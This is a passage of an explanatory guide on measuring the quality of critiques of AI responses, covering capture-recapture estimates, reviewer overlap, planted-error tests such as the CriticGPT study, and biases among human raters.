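A and C make three points each and share two, so the estimate is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 flaws. They raised four distinct flaws, which leaves an estimated half a flaw undiscovered. Both missed the condescending tone, so the true total is five. The estimate for A and B is 6. B and C have no estimate because they share no points, and the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. It gives 4.3 for A and C, 5 for A and B, and 11 for B and C.

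El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six estimators in simulated code inspections and recommended Chapman's. They tested whether an estimate would lead to the right decision about inspecting the code again, and Chapman's did better than the usual practice of never re-inspecting. Briand and colleagues, including both of these researchers, used data from real inspections of requirements documents and found that the estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The two results are compatible, because an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. But the second result is discouraging, because few developers pay for four critiques of every response.

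The estimates are too low largely because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose a response has five obvious flaws, which each critic has a 90% chance of finding, and five subtle ones, which each critic has a 10% chance of finding. On average, two critics find five flaws each and share 4.1 of them. Together they find 5.9 of the ten flaws and miss 4.1, but the estimated total of 5 × 5 / 4.1 = 6.1 flaws implies that they missed only about 0.2.

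Data from Liang and colleagues suggest that some problems in a paper are easier for reviewers to see than others. In the journal data, GPT-4 raised 11.4% of the comments that one human reviewer had made, 20.7% of those that two had made, and 31.7% of those that three or more had made. If all problems were equally easy to see, GPT-4 would be no more likely to find one that several reviewers had raised. However, some of the increase may be because broadly worded comments match more easily with all other comments, including GPT-4's.

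Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimator, which allows for such differences. Its simplest form multiplies the number of points that only one of *k* critics raised by (*k* − 1) / *k* and adds the result to the number of distinct points. The three rice critics raised five distinct points, two of which were each raised by only one critic, so the estimate is 5 + 2 × 2/3 ≈ 6.3.

No estimator can correct the underestimate caused by a habit that all the critics share, such as not opening links, because flaws that none of them looks for never enter the counts. If the critics specialise, the estimate will instead be too high, because a critic who checks only facts and one who checks only tone will raise few of the same points.

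Estimates for critiques also depend on decisions about individual points. If C adds one false complaint, the estimate for A and C rises from 4.5 to 6. If a coder instead decides that A's and C's complaints about length don't match, the estimate rises to 9. For short critiques, capture-recapture therefore works best across many responses, as a rough sign of which kinds of response need another critic.

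### How much independent experts overlap

Fiske and Fogg (1990) studied reviews of papers submitted to journals, in an article called *But the reviewers are making different criticisms of my paper!* Two independent reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common, as Hubbard (1990) recounts in *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*

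Gusev's much larger dataset gives similar results. At ICLR in 2020, before reviewers could use ChatGPT, reviews contained an average of 7.0 criticisms, and two reviews of the same paper shared an average of 0.48. At least half of the pairs must therefore have shared none. A third review added, on average, 6.2 criticisms that the first two hadn't made. Putting the averages for single reviews and pairs into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives about 100 possible criticisms per paper, though Gusev's strict matching rule probably makes this figure too high. Overlap has risen since 2020, partly because of model-written reviews.

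Liang and colleagues found more overlap. They collected reviews of 3,096 papers accepted by *Nature* and 14 related journals, and of 1,709 accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers from ICLR in 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 extracted the criticisms from each review, matched them between reviews and rated how close each match was. The researchers kept matches rated at least "strongly related". On average, 28.6% of one human reviewer's comments on a journal paper matched a second human reviewer's, compared with 35.3% for ICLR papers.

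Pairs of ICLR reviewers overlapped most on rejected papers, where they shared 43.8% of comments, compared with 23.5% on papers chosen for oral presentation (the top 5% of those accepted). The abstract gives 43.8% as GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers on rejected papers, but the detailed results put that at 47.1%. Rejected papers probably have more obvious flaws. A developer who compares two teams of critics should therefore give both teams the same responses to critique, or the team with the worse responses may look more reliable.

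Liang and colleagues' figure for ICLR is more than three times Gusev's for 2020. The formulas can't explain this, because Gusev used the overlap coefficient, which is never lower than the share of one reviewer's points that match when each point has at most one partner. The years and samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the matching rules. Gusev required two criticisms to state the same problem in the same element of the paper, whereas two comments can be strongly related without meeting that requirement.

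Kim and colleagues used a rule between these two. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same target, even if their evidence differed. The researchers split the human reviews into criticisms by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraphs. A language model then compared pairs of criticisms, and the researchers corrected the totals for the model's error rates. This rule produced the 25.8% overlap between human reviewers.

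The same study also measured the share of all possible pairs of criticisms from two reviewers that matched. It was 3.4% for two human reviewers and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. However, longer lists lower this share even when the reviewers agree completely. If each criticism has one counterpart, two identical lists of nine criticisms form 81 pairs, of which nine, or 11%, match. Two identical lists of four form 16 pairs, of which four, or 25%, match. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and the AI reviews 4.2, so the sixfold difference exaggerates how much more alike the AI reviews were.

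Usability researchers call the differences between evaluators' lists of problems the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed 11 studies of three common usability evaluation methods, including thinking-aloud tests, in which users describe their thoughts as they work. Average any-two agreement, which measures the overlap between two evaluators' lists, ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect occurred with both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute it to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Most instructions to critics probably have at least one of these faults.

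Some of the variation comes from evaluators seeing different things. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 results with a median any-two agreement of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from a study in which four teams tested a calendar program in their own ways. The teams reported 162 problems, of which only one was reported by all four. Only one study in the review explained how the researchers decided that two descriptions referred to the same problem.

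Critics all read the same response, so the best comparison is with usability evaluators who watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse four recorded sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave recordings of five users to 19 experienced professionals. Nine watched sessions with a moderator and ten watched sessions without one. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person considered critical or serious, the share was 50% in the moderated group and 40% in the unmoderated group.

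*Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, describes the matching in unusual detail. Four evaluators watched 16 people look for a flight on an airline's website and recorded 119 issues. The researchers removed 18 duplicates within evaluators' lists and another 40 by merging matching issues across lists, then discarded 23 that were suggestions or observations rather than problems. This left 38 problems and an any-two agreement of 41%. If they had kept the suggestions and observations, agreement would have been about 36%. The two evaluators who identified the duplicates also had the highest agreement of any pair, at 48%. That could easily be a coincidence, since there were only six pairs, but it is a good reason not to let critics match their own points.

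The peer-review and usability studies use different formulas, so the table below converts their results to a Jaccard index. The conversion is rough because it assumes that both reviewers made the same number of points.

| Study | Material | Reported overlap | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev | ICLR reviews, 2020 | 10.5% of the shorter review | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Reviews in *Nature*-family journals | 25.8% of one reviewer's points | 15% |
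| Liang and colleagues | Reviews in *Nature*-family journals | 28.6% of one reviewer's points | 17% |
| Liang and colleagues | ICLR reviews, 2022 and 2023 | 35.3% of one reviewer's points | 21% |
| Hertzum and colleagues | Recordings of 5 users | 30% to 31% any-two agreement | 30% to 31% |
| Sauro and colleagues | Recordings of 16 users | 41% any-two agreement | 41% |

On a common scale, the usability evaluators overlapped at least about twice as much as the reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study. A recording shows evaluators when a user gets stuck, while reviewers of a long paper have to decide where to look. Critics of a short response may be closer to the usability evaluators, but some of their overlap would be due to chance because there is less to criticise.

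Reviewers also often disagree on scores and decisions. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that share would have been 75%, so they agreed more than chance would predict. Comparing this half with the 25.8% for criticisms would be misleading, because a committee chooses between two options, while a reviewer writes an open-ended list.

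Evaluators can also find the same problem and rate its severity very differently. In the 2014 study by Hertzum and colleagues, at least one person rated a problem "critical" while another rated it "minor" for 24% of the problems that more than one person reported in the moderated group, and for 30% in the other group. With nine or ten people in a group, it is fairly likely that some pair will disagree this way, so any two particular evaluators would have done so less often.

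### Asking critics about each other's points

Since leaving out a point isn't the same as denying it, low overlap doesn't show that critics disagree. The simplest way to find out why a critic left out a point is to ask. After the critics submit their critiques, the developer shows each of them the points that only others raised and asks whether each one is true and whether it matters. The three rice critics raised eight of a possible 15 points (three critics times five flaws), which leaves seven questions. They might answer like this:

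| Critic | Point raised only by others | Answer | Reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P4 condescending tone | False: a beginner might need the explanation | disagreement |
| A | P5 non-existent citation | True: did not open the link | oversight |
| B | P2 no advice on quick cooling | True: did not know it mattered | oversight |
| B | P3 excess length | True, but too minor to mention | different threshold |
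| B | P5 non-existent citation | True: did not open the link | oversight |
| C | P1 wrong storage time | True: did not check it | oversight |
| C | P4 condescending tone | False: the tone is friendly | disagreement |

Critics B and C raised none of the same points, but they now agree on four of the five flaws and disagree only about tone. More critics, or a checklist that includes opening links, would help with the four oversights. The disagreement about tone needs either a clearer standard or an acceptance that people differ.

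Two expert comments in Kim and colleagues' study show why a developer should ask separately whether a criticism is true and whether it matters. An AI reviewer complained that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. Another AI reviewer complained that an air-pollution paper hadn't corrected a known bias in its data. The expert rejected this as false and cited the lines that described the correction. If the experts had been asked only whether they agreed with each criticism, both would have answered "no".

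Kim and colleagues' ratings also suggest that a criticism made by only one critic isn't much less likely to be correct than one that others also made. The scientists judged 81.8% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct when no human reviewer had made them, and 84.4% when one had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criticisms that no human had made were somewhat less likely to be rated highly significant (57.6% compared with 63.5%). This is only indirect evidence for cross-checking, because the criticisms came from models and the raters were outside experts rather than the reviewers who had left the points out.

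Cross-checking is biased toward acceptance, because accepting a plausible complaint is easier than investigating it. The developer can reduce this bias by rewording the points neutrally, hiding who made them and asking for a reason with each answer. Mixing in a few false points, such as "The response never mentions refrigeration," also helps. If a critic accepts a false point, the developer should give less weight to that critic's other acceptances.

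## Testing critics against known errors

Critics who check one another's points can only consider flaws that at least one of them raised. If nobody opened the link in the rice response, cross-checking won't reveal that the citation doesn't exist, and the critics will seem to agree just as well as if they had caught the error. To find out what a whole group of critics misses, a developer needs responses with known flaws. Developers usually get these by planting the flaws.

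### Planting errors and scoring the critiques

A planted-error test has five steps:

1. Choose responses that knowledgeable people have already checked.
2. Alter some of them, for example by changing a storage time to ten days or deleting the advice to cool rice quickly, and record exactly what is wrong.
3. Mix the altered responses with unaltered ones and give them to critics who don't know which are which.
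4. Have someone other than the critics decide which planted errors each critique identifies.
5. Check every other claim in the critiques.

The errors should reflect what the developer wants critics to notice. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial in which researchers put ten errors into each of five published medical papers for trainee doctors to review. The researchers based the errors on a set list of topics in statistics and research methods, and chose papers old enough that the trainees were unlikely to have read them.

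Scorers have to be strict about what counts as finding an error. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a scoring mistake in which a critique gets credit for a complaint that is related to the planted error but doesn't identify it. If the planted error is the ten-day storage time, "the storage advice could be clearer" shouldn't count.

Recall is now the share of planted errors that a critic found, and precision is the share of the critic's claims that are true. Suppose a developer plants 10 errors across several responses, and a critic finds 6 of them and makes 4 further claims. On checking, 3 of the 4 turn out to describe real flaws that were there all along, and 1 is false. Recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Precision is 9/10, or 0.90, but only because someone checked the further claims:

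| Treatment of the 4 further claims | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Count them all as false | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Check each one | 9/10 = 0.90 |

The uncertainty is much greater with long critiques. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had AI systems review ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system made 512 comments and found 71 of the errors. Litvak didn't check whether the remaining comments were correct, so the system's precision could be anywhere from about 0.14, if they were all false, to 1, if they were all true.

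The 3 true extra claims also mean that the responses in the example had at least 13 flaws. Recall should still be calculated only from the 10 planted errors, which gives 0.60. Adding the 3 natural flaws would inflate it to 9/13, or 0.69, because natural flaws are counted only if this critic finds them. Ten errors are also too few to measure recall well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, and even with 100 planted errors it would run from about 0.50 to 0.69.

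Experts can have surprisingly low recall. The *BMJ* asked 607 of its peer reviewers to take part in a test with three reports of randomised trials, each containing nine planted major errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, a recall of about 0.3, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

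### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues' 2024 study relied on planted errors. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 and is far behind current models, but the study is still useful evidence about people who write and judge critiques.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To avoid easy bugs, they tried each one on a model critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers performed poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

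Contractors from the same pool then wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Judges saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Did it point out the reference bug, the one described to the judge?
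- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a made-up problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On natural bugs that a person had already caught, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did.

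Judges agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. This makes sense because a judge with a description of the bug only has to look for it in the critique, while a judge deciding whether a critique is comprehensive has to know about every serious problem in the code.

Judges also agreed much more on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a reference bug than when they judged ordinary low-rated code without one. The description probably helped, but the reference bugs had been inserted and were more severe than natural bugs, which may have made the better critique more obvious. The researchers also broke ties at random, so two judges who both considered the critiques equally good would count as disagreeing half the time.

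Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code with inserted bugs. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, as scored by GPT-4 instead of human judges. The researchers suspect that lower agreement among the human judges who compared the critiques produced a worse reward model, the model that scores critiques during training, but they didn't test this.

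Other explanations are also plausible. Many unaltered answers contain no serious bug, so a critic has less to learn from them, and judges without a reference may not notice what a critique has missed. A developer could narrow down the explanations by training another critic on the altered code while hiding the bug descriptions from the judges. If that critic did well, the bugs themselves would matter more than the judges' agreement about them.

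The study's test on "flawless" ChatGPT responses had no planted errors. Contractors downgraded 24% of responses with a critique and 6% without one, but these rates are hard to compare because the 24% covers only responses in which CriticGPT alleged a problem. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" responses, the downgrades would be 6% of the total, the same as the rate without critiques. A fairer comparison would have had other contractors re-rate the same flagged responses without the critique.

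### How far judges of critiques agree

Judges may agree more about the revisions a critique leads to than about the critique itself. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had three PhD students choose the better of two critiques or call a tie, and separately do the same for the revised responses a model wrote after reading each critique. Pairs of students agreed in 58.5% to 63% of cases for critiques and 73.5% to 79.5% for revisions. Kappa, estimated from how often the students chose each option overall, would be roughly 0.37 for critiques and 0.64 for revisions, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

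The critiques that people preferred also didn't reliably produce better revisions. Yu and colleagues compared their own critic with three others. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that their critic won minus the percentage it lost:

| Compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | +31 | +22.5 |
| A larger model | +50.5 | +19.5 |
| The same model trained on preferences between critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |

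The critic trained on preferences came closest to winning on critiques, but its revisions were no better than the others'. Yu and colleagues found that its critiques were often thorough but vague about what to change. For example, when the question was what a steel rocking chair is made of, this critic suggested citing academic studies, and the revised response cited an unnamed study in the *Journal of Materials Science*.

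Judging critiques by the revisions they lead to requires a comparison with revisions made without a critique, because a model can often improve a response on its own. When models revised their own responses with no critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original 72.6% of the time. With critiques from the best critic that Yu and colleagues trained, it preferred the revision 84.3% of the time, so most of the apparent benefit did not depend on the critique. A revision's quality also depends on the model that writes it, which may ignore a good critique.

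Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, studied judges of critiques on a much larger scale. At NeurIPS in 2022, 7,740 people rated reviews of submitted papers. When two people rated the same two reviews, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. These figures exclude ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons of overall quality. Breaking those ties at random, as McAleese and colleagues did, would lower agreement from about 70% to about 64%, so developers comparing agreement figures from different studies need to know how each study handled ties.

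Judges may also agree because they share a weakness. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with filler and repetition, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Of the four specific qualities that people rated, scores for coverage rose the most, although the padding covered nothing new. Padding a critique wouldn't increase the number of planted errors the critic caught.

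Overall ratings of reviews still give some indication of how well reviewers find errors. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers assessed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers reported.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies that plant errors have mostly tested AI critics on longer texts. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including economics, mathematics and genomics (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). To measure false claims, they also had the critics review a copy of each paper without the planted errors.

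| Test | Papers | Highest recall | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71% | not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | 71.6% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 70.6% | below 9% for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81.1% | below 10% for six of nine leading systems |

The similar recall figures are partly a coincidence, because recall depends on how hard the planted errors are. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, almost every system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A recall of 71% is therefore useful for comparing critics on the same errors, but it doesn't mean the critic finds 71% of the flaws in an ordinary paper.

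Omissions are especially hard to find. In Litvak's test, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, found a similar pattern in feedback on short stories. They damaged 326 stories by translating them into German and back ten times, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or deleting a sentence. Eight language models then wrote feedback on the damaged stories and the originals. Human raters scored whether following the feedback would repair the damage, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". The average score was 0.58 for translated stories, 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Deletions may have scored lower than translations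 because a missing sentence can leave nothing visibly wrong, whereas a clumsy translation leaves awkward phrases that feedback can point to.

Wrong citations are also hard to detect unless the critic opens the source. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewing system, Skepthical, found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical was required to retrieve the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent made by Anthropic, could have retrieved them too but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, where the models' training seemed to cover the literature already. This is a good reason to require human critics of the rice response to open the link, since just allowing them to may change little.

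Different critics often miss different errors. Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers found no additional errors, but pooling the results of different general-purpose models raised the number found from 71 to 91. Nguyen and colleagues similarly raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models. Pooling also accumulates the critics' false claims, which neither test measured.

False claims are concentrated in certain kinds of criticism, so they need separate attention. On the clean copies in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, only 3% of the leading systems' general criticisms were clearly false, compared with 30% of their mathematical criticisms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The mathematical figures are less certain because the researchers checked those criticisms with a component of Skepthical, one of the tested systems.

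The number and rate of false claims can also move in opposite directions. With a longer prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made fewer false claims about the machine-learning papers (9 instead of 12), but it made far fewer claims overall (69 instead of 131), so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. The rate matters to a developer who pays someone to check each claim, while the number matters to one worried about how many false criticisms end up in the training data.

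A critic that reports only the most important problems will have low recall even if it works as intended. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is one reason Reviewer3, a commercial system that makes only a few comments per paper, found just 26.5% of the planted errors. But a critic that reports more problems can also make more unhelpful comments. When the researchers offered their own system to the public, users voted against 283 of its comments. A language model classified the likely reason for each of these votes, and in 71% of cases it was that the comment was false, trivial or demanded an unreasonable level of detail.

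### Where planted errors mislead

A planted error may not be a real error. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of theirs and judged 33 to be valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. A critic who found all the valid errors but flagged none of the other seven would have a recall of 82.5% on that sample. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, when a model called a story with a deleted sentence perfect, raters agreed 42% of the time. Some of those stories presumably didn't need the sentence. Someone who hasn't seen the original should therefore confirm that each planted error is a flaw before critics lose marks for missing it.

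The unaltered texts may also contain errors. When a model called one of the original stories perfect, raters agreed only 58% of the time. So a criticism of an unaltered text can't be counted as false just because nobody planted an error in it.

The mix of planted errors can change a critic's overall recall. Litvak spread errors evenly across types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose a critic finds 90% of wrong facts and 10% of missing content. Its recall is 0.50 if the test contains equal numbers of each, but 0.26 if 80% of the errors are missing content. Developers should report recall for each type, and can estimate an overall figure once they know how often their own model makes each type of error.

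Planted errors also tend to differ from natural ones in difficulty. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues inserted were harder to find and more severe than the natural bugs in their comparison. But a person had already caught those natural bugs, so they were probably easier to find than natural bugs in general. Testing with both kinds of error is better than relying on one.

Training on planted errors can make this difference matter more. Without an added search step that favours longer critiques, McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. The hardest natural bugs may also be a problem. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic gave contractors no significant help in picking the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem. If a language model plants the errors, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test, they may be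 mistakes that other language models can easily detect, which would inflate recall.

Matters of taste have no correct answers to test critics against, so Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty and significance. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, raters agreed fairly well on whether feedback was specific to the story (alpha 0.61), but barely agreed on whether a story that a model had called perfect really was (alpha 0.15). If a developer planted an insult in the rice response, almost every critic should object, but that wouldn't show whether critics are right about milder condescension. For complaints like that, it makes more sense to show the passage to a sample of users and record how many object. If 30% of them find the explanation of refrigerators condescending, critic B has described a real reaction, even though most users don't share it.

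## Systematic bias in critiques

Critics who share a bias can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in models' responses and then checked a sample themselves. For some responses, hidden instructions told the model to sound either unsure or authoritative. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error:

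| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the writing became more confident, the crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind, so their figures are rough, but chance can't explain the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%. Measuring agreement between crowdworkers would not reveal the problem, because two crowdworkers who each flagged 2.2% of the authoritative responses at random would still agree on 95.7% of them.

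Detecting bias therefore requires either an outside reference, like the researchers' own checks, or an experiment in which the developer changes something that shouldn't affect a critique and sees whether the critique changes.

### Severity and halo effects

Critics vary in severity, from those who judge everything harshly to those who let most things pass. Severity can affect how many points a critic raises, how serious the critic makes them sound, and the verdict. Correlations between critics don't reveal differences in severity. If one critic scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly even though the second critic's are all two points higher.

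A developer can detect severity by assigning responses to critics at random and comparing the critics' averages. Without random assignment, a critic who received the worst responses would look severe. The comparison shows only who is severe relative to the others, so the developer needs responses with known flaws to find out whether every critic is too lenient.

A halo effect occurs when one flaw or strength affects how a critic judges everything else. Critic B, annoyed by the tone of the rice response, might call clear storage steps confusing. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by showing crowdworkers responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, but not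 for repetition, so they weren't finding fault in every category. Some may have treated a true statement about the wrong subject as a factual error, which would be a misunderstanding of that category rather than a halo effect.

A cleaner test would use two versions of the rice response that differ only in whether the opening line is condescending. If critics of the condescending version complain more about the storage steps, which are identical in both, the tone has affected their judgement. It isn't enough to find that complaints about tone and complaints about steps often occur together in ordinary data, because some responses are both rude and confusing.

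### Hidden flaws and first impressions

Critics tend to notice flaws that are visible on the page and miss those that take work to check. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from one group of people with the errors that another group had marked. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This may partly reflect a real preference, since users have good reason to be annoyed when they get no answer. But people can also spot a refusal at a glance, whereas they often have to look up a false statement to learn that it is false.

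Planted errors can reveal flaws that all critics overlook. A developer can also use them to test the effect of visibility, by planting the same error in different places. If critics catch the ten-day storage time much more often in the opening line than in the sixth paragraph, detection depends on an error's position as well as its seriousness.

Critics can also give too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call anchoring. The annotation form itself can cause this. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall scores of people who first checked a list of errors tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who never saw the list.

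A form that asks about specific topics can raise agreement between critics. In 2023, the ICLR review form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Gusev found that deleting this field from the reviews lowered the overlap between reviewers' criticisms by 1.1 percentage points, while deleting the "questions" field from the 2024 reviews lowered it by 0.2. A developer who adds a question about safety to the form should expect critics to agree more about safety, even if they are no better at judging it.

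Seeing earlier critiques can help or mislead reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of code review, cites work by Spadini and colleagues in which seeing a colleague's comment about a bug led reviewers to find more bugs of the same kind, but could also bias what they looked for. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who saw a model's suggested labels tended to favour those labels. Yet they agreed with unassisted annotators as much as the unassisted annotators agreed with each other. The bias was probably small, but it would not have shown up in the agreement figures alone.

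Developers can test for anchoring by showing an earlier critique to a random half of the critics. If that critique complains about length, the difference in how often the two halves complain about length measures its influence. To tell whether that influence is good or bad, developers also have to check whether the extra complaints are true and whether the critics missed other flaws.

### Differences between people and between days

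Annotators can disagree because they understand the task differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. A developer may want to represent all the annotators' values when those differ, but should rewrite the question if annotators have read it differently.

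Differential item functioning, a test for systematic bias that comes from research on exams, compares people from different groups who are similar overall and checks whether they respond differently to a particular item. Suppose food-safety inspectors and home cooks are about equally severe overall, but 60% of the inspectors and 20% of the cooks object when a response omits the advice to cool rice quickly. The gap shows that background affects this criticism, but not which group is right. Here the inspectors know something that the cooks don't, but if the groups differed about tone, a beginner's reaction could matter more than an expert's.

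The same critic may also write a different critique on another day. To measure this, a developer has critics critique some of the same responses again, after long enough for them to forget what they wrote. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a suitable calculation, which is Krippendorff's alpha with the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the sets of codes a person gave to the same text on two occasions. If critic B first raises the storage time and the tone, and later raises the storage time and the missing cooling advice, the two critiques share one of three distinct points, so the distance between them is 0.67.

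Even simple choices are not very repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases, and in 58.6% of the 29 comparisons where their original preference was slight. They could also answer "about the same", so not every inconsistency was a reversal.

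In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels. The two sequences of labels were similar but offset by one step. This is only one reader, but critics may behave similarly. On rereading the rice response, B might object to the same explanation of refrigerators but call it too long instead of condescending. The developer should check for such cases before concluding that B is careless.

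Inconsistent annotators can have a large effect on a dataset. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of harm, the majority judgement changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also change some majorities, and the new judgements aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that repeat tests can't catch every problem. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent while answering a different question from the one the developer meant.

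### Reasons that did not drive the judgement

Critics sometimes explain a judgement with reasons that didn't influence it. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

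Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who compare AI responses do something similar. Fifty people each chose the better of two responses in 20 comparisons. Four times per person, the next page displayed the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Only 9% of the 200 justifications objected to the swap. Language models sorted the justifications by the response they described, and Wu checked the results:

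| Content of the justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Says that this is not the response the person chose | 9.0% |
| Describes the response the person really chose | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

The 21% are the strongest evidence, because a feature of the rejected response can hardly explain why someone chose the other one. The headline figure of 91% undetected swaps is less informative, because people who described their original choice may have half-noticed the swap or written from memory. The page also showed only one response, whereas real annotation tools often show both throughout.

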